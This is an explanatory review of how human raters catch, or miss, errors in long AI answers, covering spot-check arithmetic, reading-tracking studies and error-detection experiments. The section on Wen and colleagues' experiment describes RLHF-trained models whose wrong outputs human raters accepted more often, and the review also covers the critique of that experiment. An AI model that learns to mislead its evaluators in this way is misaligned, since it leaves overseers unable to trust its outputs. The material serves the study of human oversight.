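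Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes. Suppose the organizer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule. By their formula, she needs 299 passed checks if she makes no mistakes, and 332 if she does nine in ten checks correctly. (Both numbers exceed 100 because random draws can repeat.) She can't simply do more checks in the same time, because each would get less attention and add another chance of wrongly rejecting a good schedule. Their study had no human participants, so these accuracy rates are assumptions.

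Raters can make the same kind of mistake in the five-check example. A rater who notices only half the errors she looks at would miss both errors in the ten-claim answer 56% of the time, about as often as one who notices every error she looks at would with 20 claims.

### Comparing two responses

Bańka and Chudziak's formula extends to preference pairs, which their paper doesn't consider. Suppose response A has no false claims, response B has two, and the responses are otherwise equally good and equally long. The rater checks five random claims in each. If she finds an error in B, she picks A. If she finds none, which happens with probability q, she has no reason to prefer either. If she then flips a coin, her overall chance of picking A is 1 − q/2. If she instead picks the response that looks better, and that is B, her overall chance of picking A is only 1 − q.

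| Claims in each response | Votes for A if undecided raters flip a coin | Votes for A if undecided raters choose by looks and B looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 78% |
| 20 | 72% | 45% |
| 40 | 62% | 24% |
| 80 | 56% | 12% |

A reward model trained on these votes learns a score gap of 2.1 from a share of 89% and a gap of 0.24 from a share of 56%, so its penalty for the same two errors is about eight times smaller when the responses are long. In the last column, it learns to score the response with the errors higher once the responses have about 20 claims or more.

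Adding raters helps less than it could, because a vote doesn't record what the rater found. If ten raters each check their own five claims in an 80-claim response, the chance that at least one finds an error is 73%. But if only one does, that rater's vote counts the same as each of the other nine, which are guesses. Asking raters which claim they found false would keep the information.

### How much checking is worth a rater's time

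So far the budget has been fixed, but raters also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best choice with a model from search theory. A draft contains an error with probability h. If the error is there, checking for V minutes finds it with chance 1 − e^(−V/t), where t is the average time it takes to find. Fixing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs L minutes later on. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected cost, which holds until

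V = t × ln(h / h₀), where h₀ = t / (L − R)

If h is below h₀, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours, so h₀ is 0.85%. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error and 18 minutes when 30% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking. A better AI model would save the checker time without improving the final work, until its error rate fell below h₀. This result depends on the search formula, and Lijo finds that it doesn't hold under others.

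Lijo doesn't vary the length of the draft, but a longer draft presumably takes longer to search, which raises t. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time rises from 12 minutes at t = 5 to 22 minutes at t = 20, then falls to 16 minutes at t = 40. It reaches zero at t = 59, so past a certain length even a checker who bears all the consequences of her mistakes should not check at all. The share of drafts with a missed error rises throughout, from 0.85% at t = 5 to 10% at t = 59.

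Raters usually lose very little from a missed error. A rater has nothing to repair, so with t = 5 and a 10% error rate, checking is worth her time only if she would lose more than 50 minutes to a missed error. If she earns a flat fee and nobody audits her work, she loses nothing. The best checking time is then zero for her and about 12 minutes for her employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar model with separate payoffs for the worker and the institution.

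A checker can also be wrong about h. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks the drafts are ten times more reliable than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft if the true error rate is above 8.5%. But she also misses ten times as many errors, and the time lost to them leaves her 33 minutes worse off overall.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs of nine figures each, some with one planted error, and could look up the figures in company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but 96% of its reviews used either no lookups or all nine, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews.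 A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up such a line.

The experiment tested one model, whose instructions stated the costs. How a model calculates from stated costs is weak evidence about human habits, because human raters are rarely told the costs or the error rate. They have to guess how likely an answer is to be wrong, probably from how good it looks and how the last few turned out.

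## How far raters read: evidence from mouse and eye tracking

A rater who reads from the top and stops early can't notice an error further down, and in GPT-4o's biographies, facts after the first sentence were less reliable than those in it. Her vote doesn't show where she stopped, so researchers have to track her reading to find out. At least three studies since 2025 have done this with people judging AI responses.

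### How the recordings work

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) built PreferRead, a set of preference pairs with a record of how each rater read them, which they describe in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They blurred all the text on the screen, and raters moved the cursor over it to bring a small area into focus. The software logged which words the cursor crossed and for how long, and a word counted as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The method comes from psychology, where Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* to collect reading data over the internet. Readers can skip words and go back, much as they normally do. According to *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), the method's reading times correlate strongly with those from eye tracking.

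In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker that measured participants' gaze position 60 times a second. Readers' eyes cross a page in jumps and take in text only during the short stops between them, called fixations. The researchers matched each fixation to the nearest word. Because the recorded position tends to drift up or down a line, they also had to correct fixations that seemed to land on the wrong line.

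Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used participants' own webcams to estimate where they looked while chatting with AI models, and logged mouse activity about ten times a second. Webcam gaze estimates are rough, and the researchers accepted anyone who reached 70% accuracy in a calibration test.

| Method | Raters | Material | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
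| Cursor over blurred text | 300 online workers | 1,000 preference pairs | 356 words per item on average, including the prompt |
| Laboratory eye tracker | 24 people with at least a master's degree | 360 prompts with two responses each | 58 words per response on average |
| Webcam gaze and mouse log | 59 online workers | 1,336 chat tasks about Wikipedia topics | Varied, with long responses scrolling inside a box |

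These methods are useful for identifying passages that a rater can't have judged because her eyes and cursor never reached them. None of them shows whether she understood, doubted or checked a sentence.

### Where raters stopped

The PreferRead pairs are a random sample of Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. Three people judged each pair, and each of the 300 participants judged ten. All were native English speakers with an approval rating of at least 95% on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and they earned $3 for a short tutorial and the ten pairs. They were instructed to read the dialogue and both responses carefully.

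Raters rarely skipped words near the start of a response, but skipped more and more as it went on. The pattern was stronger in the response they rejected, where they skipped an average of 21.7 words, compared with 15.6 in the one they chose. It isn't clear how the researchers counted skipped words. Raters paused on 55% of the words in an average response, which would leave about 60 without a pause, so the count must leave out some of the words they didn't pause on.

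De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognise the worse response early and don't finish it. That is probably true of many pairs, but the recordings would also fit raters who stop halfway for some other reason and then reject the response because they never saw what was good in the second half.

In 54% of trials, raters returned to the prompt or a response after moving on from it, counting only visits of at least a second. They re-read the response they chose in 38% of trials, the rejected one in 25% and the prompt in 26%. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% finished on the response they then picked, which looks like a last check before voting. Most raters re-read in some of their ten trials but not all. Similarity in meaning between the two responses made no difference to how often raters re-read them.

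The movement figures are slightly inconsistent. Reading the prompt and then each response once takes two moves, and every return adds at least one more, so re-reading in 54% of trials should push the average above 2.5 moves, but the reported average is 2.47. Either some raters spent less than a second on one of the three texts, or the researchers counted moves and returns by different rules.

### Raters who agreed had not read more

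Agreement between raters in PreferRead was low. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two options picked about equally often, that means two raters chose the same response about 62% of the time. The raters matched the original label in Anthropic's data 59% of the time.

If skipping text makes ratings worse, raters who read more might be expected to agree more. De Langis and colleagues compared pairs of raters who chose the same response with pairs who didn't:

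| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words with a recorded pause | 58% | 57% | 0.683 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.006 |
| Moves between the prompt and the responses | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.001 |
| Overlap in the words they paused on (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.021 |

The share of words read made no measurable difference to agreement, but slower reading was associated with disagreement. The overlap in words fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, while switching between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed.

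The difficulty of the response pairs could explain most of this. When two responses are about equally good, raters hesitate, read slowly and switch between them, and they are also more likely to disagree. Careful reading would then accompany disagreement without causing it. The differences are also small. Raters who disagreed took about 7% longer per word, and the tests probably overstate the statistical significance of such differences, because the same trial belongs to two pairs of raters.

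The result for the share of words read is harder to explain away. De Langis and colleagues take it to mean that skimming doesn't necessarily make ratings worse. But they also point out that a rater may read little because she is careless or because one response is plainly worse. Carelessness should lower agreement and an obvious difference should raise it, so if both kinds of trial are common, the two effects could cancel and leave the average unchanged. Separating them would take an independent measure of how close in quality the responses in each pair are, such as the votes of a second group of raters.

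The comparison also excludes trials in which the rater read under 10% of the words, which made up 1.9% of all trials. The researchers suggest that some of these were accidental clicks, since raters couldn't go back to an earlier trial, but the same rule would also exclude votes cast without reading.

### Whether stopping early is a sensible economy

If someone asks for a quick pasta recipe and one of the two responses opens with three paragraphs on the history of wheat, a rater who stops there and votes for the other response will usually be right. Finishing would have taken her another minute without changing her vote. De Langis and colleagues call this habit of stopping early cognitive economy.

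*Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) compared simulated readers with people doing ordinary reading under limits of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. The simulated reader that matched people most closely had limited memory and planned its eye movements to understand as much as possible by the end. A version with unlimited memory read faster, went back less often and understood far more than people did. People therefore seem to reread partly because they forget, and they seem to use their time fairly well when in a hurry.

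Unlike those readers, who were trying to understand a text, a rater only has to choose a response. PreferRead's participants received $3 whichever response they picked, so, like any rater on a flat fee, they had reason to stop reading sooner than a developer training a model on their votes would want.

How far it makes sense to read also depends on how early a bad response's flaws appear. The responses in PreferRead date from 2022 or before, and some are bad from the first line. One response to a request for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties suggested mayonnaise and remarked that people use it as a weapon. Two fluent responses from current models are less likely to differ so visibly at the start. If they differ only in one wrong figure near the end, a rater who stops two-thirds of the way through will miss it.

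Agreement between raters can't show whether they chose well. Suppose two responses give the same medical advice, except that the last paragraph of one contains a dangerous dose. Two raters who stop before that paragraph and prefer the dangerous response for its neater headings agree perfectly. A third who reads to the end disagrees with both, so the only careful reader lowers agreement. Across a dataset, raters who share a shortcut will look more reliable than raters who each check something different.

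PreferRead can't settle this because it doesn't record which response was actually better. The original label is only one earlier rater's opinion. Close reading also doesn't guarantee a good choice. The rater in the mayonnaise example spent longest on the odd sentence about weapons, then chose the response containing it as more helpful than the other, which suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix.

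### Short responses in an eye-tracking laboratory

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took their prompts and responses from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and ranked chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they picked the two responses furthest apart in the volunteers' ranking. Participants read the prompt, rated each response on a separate screen, and then chose between the two. Each participant received 45 prompts and judged 30, so they could skip up to 15 on topics they knew too little about.

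These conditions were close to ideal. The participants were highly educated, sat in a laboratory with a camera on their eyes, and read responses of about 58 words that fitted on the screen. They still didn't fixate on 51% of the words. People can follow a text without looking straight at every word, especially short and predictable words, so the 55% recorded in PreferRead is not by itself evidence of skimming, although the two methods count words slightly differently. Better evidence of skimming in PreferRead is that the skipped words are concentrated towards the end.

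Participants spent longer per word on the rejected responses than on the preferred ones. They also made more fixations on each word, and the first fixation lasted longer. All three differences were small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and were similar in the 107 pairs that three participants had judged.

This does not necessarily contradict PreferRead, where the rejected response got less attention, because "rejected" means something different here. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the original volunteers' labels, which their own laboratory participants matched only 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the participant preferred the "rejected" response. The extra time may therefore reflect differences between the texts more than the readers' opinions. For example, the volunteers' favourites were longer, and people may spend more time per word on a short text.

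New readers matched the volunteers' rankings only 58% of the time, a little more often than chance, even though the rankings combined at least three people's judgments and the researchers chose the pairs with the widest gaps. One of the eight groups of readers matched them 42% of the time. Without an independent check on the answers, we can't tell whether the volunteers or the new readers judged better.

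### Gaze and mouse during a chat

Chang and colleagues' study came closest to normal chatbot use. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, picked topics they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions on each. A single model answered in 641 tasks. In the other 695, two models answered side by side and the worker chose between them. Workers had to scroll to read responses too long for their text box.

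Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation. That is a weak safeguard, because the side-by-side tasks had at least six responses to read in that time. At the average adult reading speed, a person can read about 360 words in 90 seconds, or 60 words of each of six responses, even if typing the questions took no time.

Workers paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. They reached the end of short responses quickly and went back over them, but took longer to move past the early part of longer ones. They also read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one. These are averages, and workers varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, others read up to a point and turned back, and some barely read the response.

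The study probably understates how many people belong in that last group. Of the 83 workers, 39 fell below a threshold for how much of their gaze was on the responses or how much of the text they had viewed, though some may only have had poor webcams. The researchers removed 24 workers after also checking the summaries that workers had to write of their conversations. The mouse records need some caution too, because the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. The mouse followed the gaze closely on medium and long responses, where workers needed it to scroll, but only weakly on short ones.

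Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which response a worker had chosen. Models given only the text of the question and responses were right about 55% of the time, while a model also given the gaze and mouse records reached 64%. The further workers had read into the right-hand response, the more likely they were to prefer it. The researchers explain this by saying that people finish responses they like, but, as in PreferRead, reading further may also make people like a response more. An experiment could separate these effects by having some raters read both responses to the end.

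Interface logs don't always help with prediction. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) logged how 32 trained raters inspected each item while making 4,200 judgments, then asked language models to imitate individual raters. Showing a model a rater's spoken explanations of earlier choices improved the imitation most, while showing it the logs often made the imitation worse. The logs may still have held useful information, because the models saw only a few examples from each rater, whereas Chang and colleagues trained their predictor on hundreds of comparisons.

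### What happens beyond 338 words

The longest response in PreferRead has 338 words. De Langis and colleagues excluded the longest tenth of items to avoid giving raters extremely long texts, and no item exceeds 825 words in total. The responses in the laboratory study are far shorter. Chang and colleagues sorted their responses into short, medium and long, but they mostly report averages within those groups. A search found no reading-depth or scrolling records for responses of 1,000 words or more. Companies that run rating platforms could easily log scrolling, so private records may exist.

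The gap matters because the existing results fit two different habits. Raters might leave roughly the same share of any response unread, in which case skipping the last sixth of a 900-word response means missing 150 words. Or they might stop after roughly the same number of words whatever the length, and stopping after 120 would mean missing 780. De Langis and colleagues report skipping by relative position in the response, which doesn't distinguish the two habits. Their data is public, so others could compare short and long responses, but only up to 338 words. Chang and colleagues saw slower progress through longer responses, which fits either habit.

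The blurred display may itself change how far people read. Readers normally get some information from the words next to the one they are looking at, and the blur removes most of it. Raters in PreferRead spent 315 to 338 milliseconds on a word. If that counts every word in the responses, they read about 180 to 190 words a minute, well below the usual 238. In a pilot test, 20 of 68 participants mentioned the mouse tracking. Seven complained that it slowed them down, while others found it fun or said it helped them concentrate. Slower reading could make people give up sooner than they would on a normal page, though better concentration could have the opposite effect.

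The blur also hides the layout that raters use to skim. On a normal page, a rater can see at a glance that one response has headings and a summary, jump to the summary and vote, but in PreferRead she has to uncover the text piece by piece to find the summary. The study is therefore better evidence that raters stop before the end than of how they skim a long, formatted answer on a normal screen.

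## Experiments on catching errors in long answers

Reading records show which parts of an answer a rater skipped, but not whether she missed an error as a result. To find that out, researchers need answers with known errors, so that they can count how many the raters catch. Several teams have run such experiments since 2023, and raters missed many of the errors. In one experiment, raters who had passed a screening test and earned bonuses for correct verdicts still accepted about two-thirds of a trained model's wrong answers. It is much less clear that length caused the misses, because few experiments changed the length of an answer and none of those kept its errors the same.

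### Experiments that changed the length

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang, et al., 2026) comes closest to testing length directly. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 items from the Watson–Glaser test, a standard exam in critical thinking. Each item came with an AI-written analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants had to say whether the output was correct. Eight outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed only the conclusion, so the last line contradicted the reasoning. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short outputs, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

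Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length outputs give readers enough structure without overwhelming them. But each output came in only one length, and they sorted the 15 outputs (42 to 150 words) into thirds afterwards. Each group therefore contained different questions and only two or three of the faulty outputs, so one unusually tricky question could have produced the whole pattern. The uncertainty ranges also overlap, at 36–71% for medium outputs and 17–49% for long ones. Even the longest output takes less than 40 seconds to read, so this is weak evidence about 900-word answers.

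Participants caught only a quarter of the errors in the short outputs, while tossing a coin would have caught half. They earned $70 an hour and had very little to read, so low pay and reading burden are unlikely explanations. Some participants noticed a switch at the end, but many seem to have trusted the conclusion because the steps before it were sound.

Other researchers have lengthened answers by adding an explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment with explanations of three lengths. Longer ones made people more confident in the model's answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people saw a model's answer with or without an explanation. The explanation raised their accuracy to 78.2% when the answer was right and lowered it to 17.2%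 when the answer was wrong.

The wrong explanations apparently persuaded more people than they alerted, even though they usually add false statements, which should make a wrong answer easier to catch with spot checks. Neither experiment held the number of errors fixed, so they don't show what happens when the extra text is true.

People can also score well at catching errors by distrusting everything. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who judged AI answers using a reasoning trace or a summary of one. Those who found this material helpful tended to believe the answer and were worse at spotting wrong ones. People who found it unhelpful trusted the answer less and did better, but largely because most of the answers with poor explanations were wrong. A test of error detection therefore also needs plenty of correct answers to distinguish careful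 raters from those who distrust everything.

### Raters with three minutes or ten

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. They gave evaluators a fixed amount of time instead of varying the length of the answers. They compared two models before and after the training. Each had seven billion parameters, which was small even at the time.

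In one task, raters saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, raters saw a programming problem and a model's program, and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the code.

To get careful raters, the researchers screened them and paid more for correct verdicts. They hired 45 people for the questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 20 students with Python experience for the programs. After ten practice items, they dropped raters who were very inaccurate, agreed with the model blindly, cheated or wrote careless tests, which left 35 raters for the questions and 10 for the programs. A correct verdict on a question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Verdicts on programs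 paid from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict. Raters didn't know which version of the model had written an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues used three different rewards in training. They trained one question-answering model with a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

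| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | Raters whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

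Training raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' performance on the tasks. In the first row, raters did worse than chance. The column on accepted outputs covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase.

Wen and colleagues found no sign that raters worked less on the trained model's outputs, as they might have if those outputs looked fine at a glance. Raters spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 seconds on the original's. They also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. Low effort alone therefore doesn't explain why they made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs.

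These averages are all close to the time limits, so they could hide extra effort that raters would have made with more time. They would not hide a drop in effort, which is what matters here. However, time doesn't measure concentration, since someone can spend three minutes half-reading. The check also applies only to the rise, so low effort could still account for some of the mistakes raters made with both versions, although the screening and bonuses make this less likely than in ordinary rating work.

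Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since criticised the training itself in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which in their view made the training unrealistic and made it very easy for a model to exploit flaws in its reward. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general worry that optimizing for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. Wen has apparently defended the setup as realistic, according to a sceptical reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong.

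The critique weakens the experiment as evidence of what training on human approval normally does, but it matters less for how well people catch errors. Regardless of how the outputs were produced, screened raters with a financial incentive to be accurate misjudged them between 31% and 59% of the time. However, both models are far behind current ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether newer models' errors are easier or harder to spot.

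### Whether more time would help

The question-answering raters had three minutes to judge an argument about a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. At the average reading speed, a passage that long takes about 16 minutes to read, so they could get through less than a fifth of it. Unless they happened to find the right paragraph, they were judging the argument without having read the relevant text. Lack of time therefore seems a better explanation than low effort for the 41–43% of verdicts that were wrong even before training.

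The experiment can't show how much more time would have helped, because everyone had the same time limit. Groups of three to five people with no time limit set the correct answers, so the questions were answerable, but this doesn't show how often one unhurried reader would have got them right. In the experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries, which suggests that time alone is not enough.

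Correlations between time and accuracy don't tell us much about whether taking longer helps, either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with no help and others with retrieved passages, a model's explanation or both. Overall, time spent and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1). Among people who saw only a model's explanation, the correlation was −0.54, so those who took longer tended to do worse. This is probably because people who find a claim difficult are both slower and less accurate, not because deliberating made them worse.

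Randomly assigning some raters more time than others would avoid this problem, but none of these studies did so. Repeating Wen and colleagues' question task with time limits of three, ten and twenty minutes would be an easy first experiment.

### Factual answers with planted errors

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a small OpenAI model answer 100 factual questions twice, in about five or eight sentences. They planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, in one answer of each pair without changing its style. Three non-expert raters gave their preference on every pair. On average, they called 18% of pairs a tie. When they did choose, they picked the answer without the planted errors 76.8% of the time.

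Raters probably noticed errors less often than their correct choices suggest. Across all pairs, they chose correctly about 63% of the time and wrongly about 19%. If the wrong choices came from raters who had noticed nothing and guessed, about as many correct choices were probably lucky guesses. That leaves about 44% of pairs in which the rater noticed an error, even though the answers were only a few paragraphs long and some contained three errors. This estimate would be too low if some raters noticed an error but preferred the faulty answer for its writing.

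Findeis and colleagues think that time limits and fatigue could explain why people did no better. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The raters weren't experts on the topics, so lack of knowledge could matter as much.

Long source texts can also lead raters to mark errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowd workers to mark unsupported claims in AI-written hotel highlights, which are usually a single sentence drawn from a longer description. When experts reviewed a sample of the marks, slightly over half pointed to no error. The problem was worse for highlights with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers marked details as errors when they couldn't quickly find them in the description, even though the instructions encouraged keyword searches.

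If that is right, these workers were satisficing, but in the opposite direction from a rater who accepts whatever she hasn't checked. The attention checks also suggest low effort. Only 24% of the workers passed both, even though one described a hotel in Dubai with a view of the Hudson River and passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour. The long text in this study was the source, not the AI's output. Readers can easily overlook this reading burden when a study reports only the length of what raters judged, because a rater checking one sentence against a 5,000-word report has much more to read than that sentence.

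### Judging a summary whole or clause by clause

Raters can't skip to the end of a long text if they have to judge each piece of it. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with the usual one, in which a rater reads a summary and gives it a single score. The 120 summaries, of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, averaged a little over 200 words. In the clause-by-clause version, raters marked whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Three people judged each summary with each method.

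Raters agreed more closely when they judged clauses. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between raters' scores for the same story summary fell from 18.5 points to 6.8. For the biomedical summaries it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and for a set of them that copied less of the source text, it fell from 11.7 to 9.3. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

A smaller spread in scores doesn't prove that raters read more carefully, because averaging over clauses also reduces the spread. If a summary has 24 clauses and each rater misjudges one clause in ten at random, their scores will differ by only about six points, since mistakes in both directions partly cancel. A single overall score isn't averaged this way, so one rater may give 70 where another gives 90. Raters who approve nearly every clause without checking would also agree closely. Still, a method that cancels random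 mistakes is useful even if raters are no more careful than before.

A smaller test with planted errors provides better evidence. Krishna and colleagues altered one clause in each of 50 summaries, by swapping a name or reversing a statement, and mixed these with 50 unaltered ones. Raters who judged the clauses against the source were right 93% of the time. If every mistake was a missed error, they still caught 86% of the errors. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source made almost no difference to accuracy.

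That is about twice the rate estimated from Findeis and colleagues' pairs, but the two groups of raters had very different jobs. Krishna's raters were experienced freelancers who had the source in front of them and earned $15–20 for each hour they actually worked. Almost all of them said in the questionnaire that they needed to read the whole source first. One had started by skimming but found it easier to read everything.

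The drawback of rating each clause is that it takes a long time. Raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause. At roughly ten words a clause, that is about 16 minutes for a 227-word story summary, which takes one minute to read, and about an hour for a 900-word response. To save time, Krishna and colleagues tried using only a random half of the clauses in each summary. These scores still ranked the summaries much as the full scores did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order), but the spread between raters grew by 30–40%.

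They warn that checking half the clauses may not work for summaries with very few errors. Their systems made so many errors that any half would contain some. Spot checks have the same limit, which probably matters more for current models because they tend to make fewer errors.

Asking about parts doesn't guarantee agreement either. When two groups of workers in Schmidtová and colleagues' study marked errors in the same highlights, their marks overlapped very little, scoring 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 for shorter descriptions and 0.34 for longer ones. It probably matters that these workers could mark as many or as few passages as they liked, while Krishna's raters had to judge every clause.

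Few researchers have used the clause-by-clause method. Krishna and colleagues reviewed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 on long summaries and found that 73% included no human judgments of those summaries. Of the 44 that included them, 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole, and only 12 reported how well their raters agreed.

### An experiment that would isolate length

The closest thing to a controlled test of length used models as judges instead of people. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) generated answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and inserted false or harmful statements into one copy and matching correct or harmless ones into another. As the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the better copy less often as answers got longer, and did worst when the error was in the middle. A reward model that outputs only a score was steadier across lengths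 and did best on errors near the end. People who read from the top and stop early would show neither pattern, since they would do best on errors near the start. Because the answers had one inserted error per 1,000 tokens, a judge that checked a fixed number of random claims would have done about equally well at every length, so GPT-4o's decline must have some other cause. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and access to search also matters. On Findeis and colleagues' pairs, it agreed with the truth 63% of the time with a simple prompt, worse than the people did, and 81% of the time when it could search the web.

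A search found no experiment that lengthened an answer, kept its errors the same and measured how many of them people caught. Friedman and colleagues call for future studies that use outputs of about 50, 100 and 150 words containing the same information. Those studies would test the effect of wordiness, but the formal model concerns answers that are longer because they contain more claims. Testing the model requires adding true claims around an unchanged error.

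Such an experiment could start with factual answers of about 150 words and ten claims, with one false statement in each answer. Raters could check the claims against a short source supplied with the task, so catching the error would not depend on expertise. The researchers would lengthen each answer to 300, 600 and 1,200 words with true, relevant sentences and leave the false one unchanged. It would appear equally often near the start, in the middle and near the end. Like Huang and colleagues, they would also make a clean copy of every version, with a true statement in place of the false one, to count false alarms. Raters would mark the sentence they think is false, because a correct verdict on the whole answer can be a lucky guess.

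Each rater would see only one version of any answer. Some raters would have five minutes per answer, some would have time in proportion to the answer's length, and some would have no limit. Within each group, a random half would earn a bonus for every error they caught and lose part of the bonus for every false alarm.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Raters catch fewer errors in longer answers with five minutes, but not when the time grows with the length | Too little time |
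| They catch fewer in longer answers even with no limit, and the bonus closes most of the gap | Low effort |
| They catch fewer in longer answers even with no limit, and the bonus makes no difference | Longer answers are harder to check even for people who try, perhaps because of fatigue or memory |
| They catch fewer only when the error is near the end | Raters read from the top and stop |
| They catch the same share at every length | Length is not the cause, and earlier results reflect difficulty or persuasive errors |

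Several of these could be true at once, and the comparison between groups would show roughly how much each contributes.

The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If raters check five random claims, they will catch a single error 50% of the time among ten claims, 25% among 20 and 12.5% among 40. Reliably detecting the drop from 50% to 25% would take about 60 judgments at each length, and detecting the drop from 25% to 12.5% would take about 150. With 150 judgments of faulty answers and 150 of clean ones at each of the four lengths, the five-minute group would take about 100 hours of raters' time, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' study.

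## Reviewing long code and reasoning traces

In the experiment just outlined, a rater could catch the planted false statement by checking one sentence. Errors in programs and reasoning traces are often harder to find because the parts depend on one another. One function may return a time in minutes while another, 300 lines later, treats the number as seconds. Each function looks correct on its own, so a rater who reads only one of them can't find the bug.

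Suppose a program has 20 sections and a rater reads ten of them at random. She has a 50% chance of reading any particular section, but only a 24% chance of reading any particular pair (10/20 × 9/19). If finding an error requires reading three particular sections, the chance drops to 11%. She can improve these odds by following the connections, such as by looking up each function where the program uses it, but then she has to remember what she read earlier. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, cites evidence that reviewers' working memory affects how well they find defects spread across several places.

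Dependence between the parts of an output can also help a rater. Running a program tests many of its parts at once, and if the last line of a trace is wrong, the trace contains a mistake somewhere. But neither check shows where the mistake is, and a program can pass a few tests and still fail on other inputs.

### Defects found per line and per hour

Programmers have long reviewed one another's code before using it, and researchers have counted the defects they find. The best-known figures come from a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in 2006. Smart Bear, which made the review tool used in the study, describes the results in an article on CMCrossroads. Fifty developers reviewed every change to Cisco's conferencing software, and the tool recorded the lines of code, hours spent and defects found in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines.

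Smart Bear measured defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. The company recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It suspects that anyone reviewing more than 1,000 lines an hour isn't looking at the code at all.

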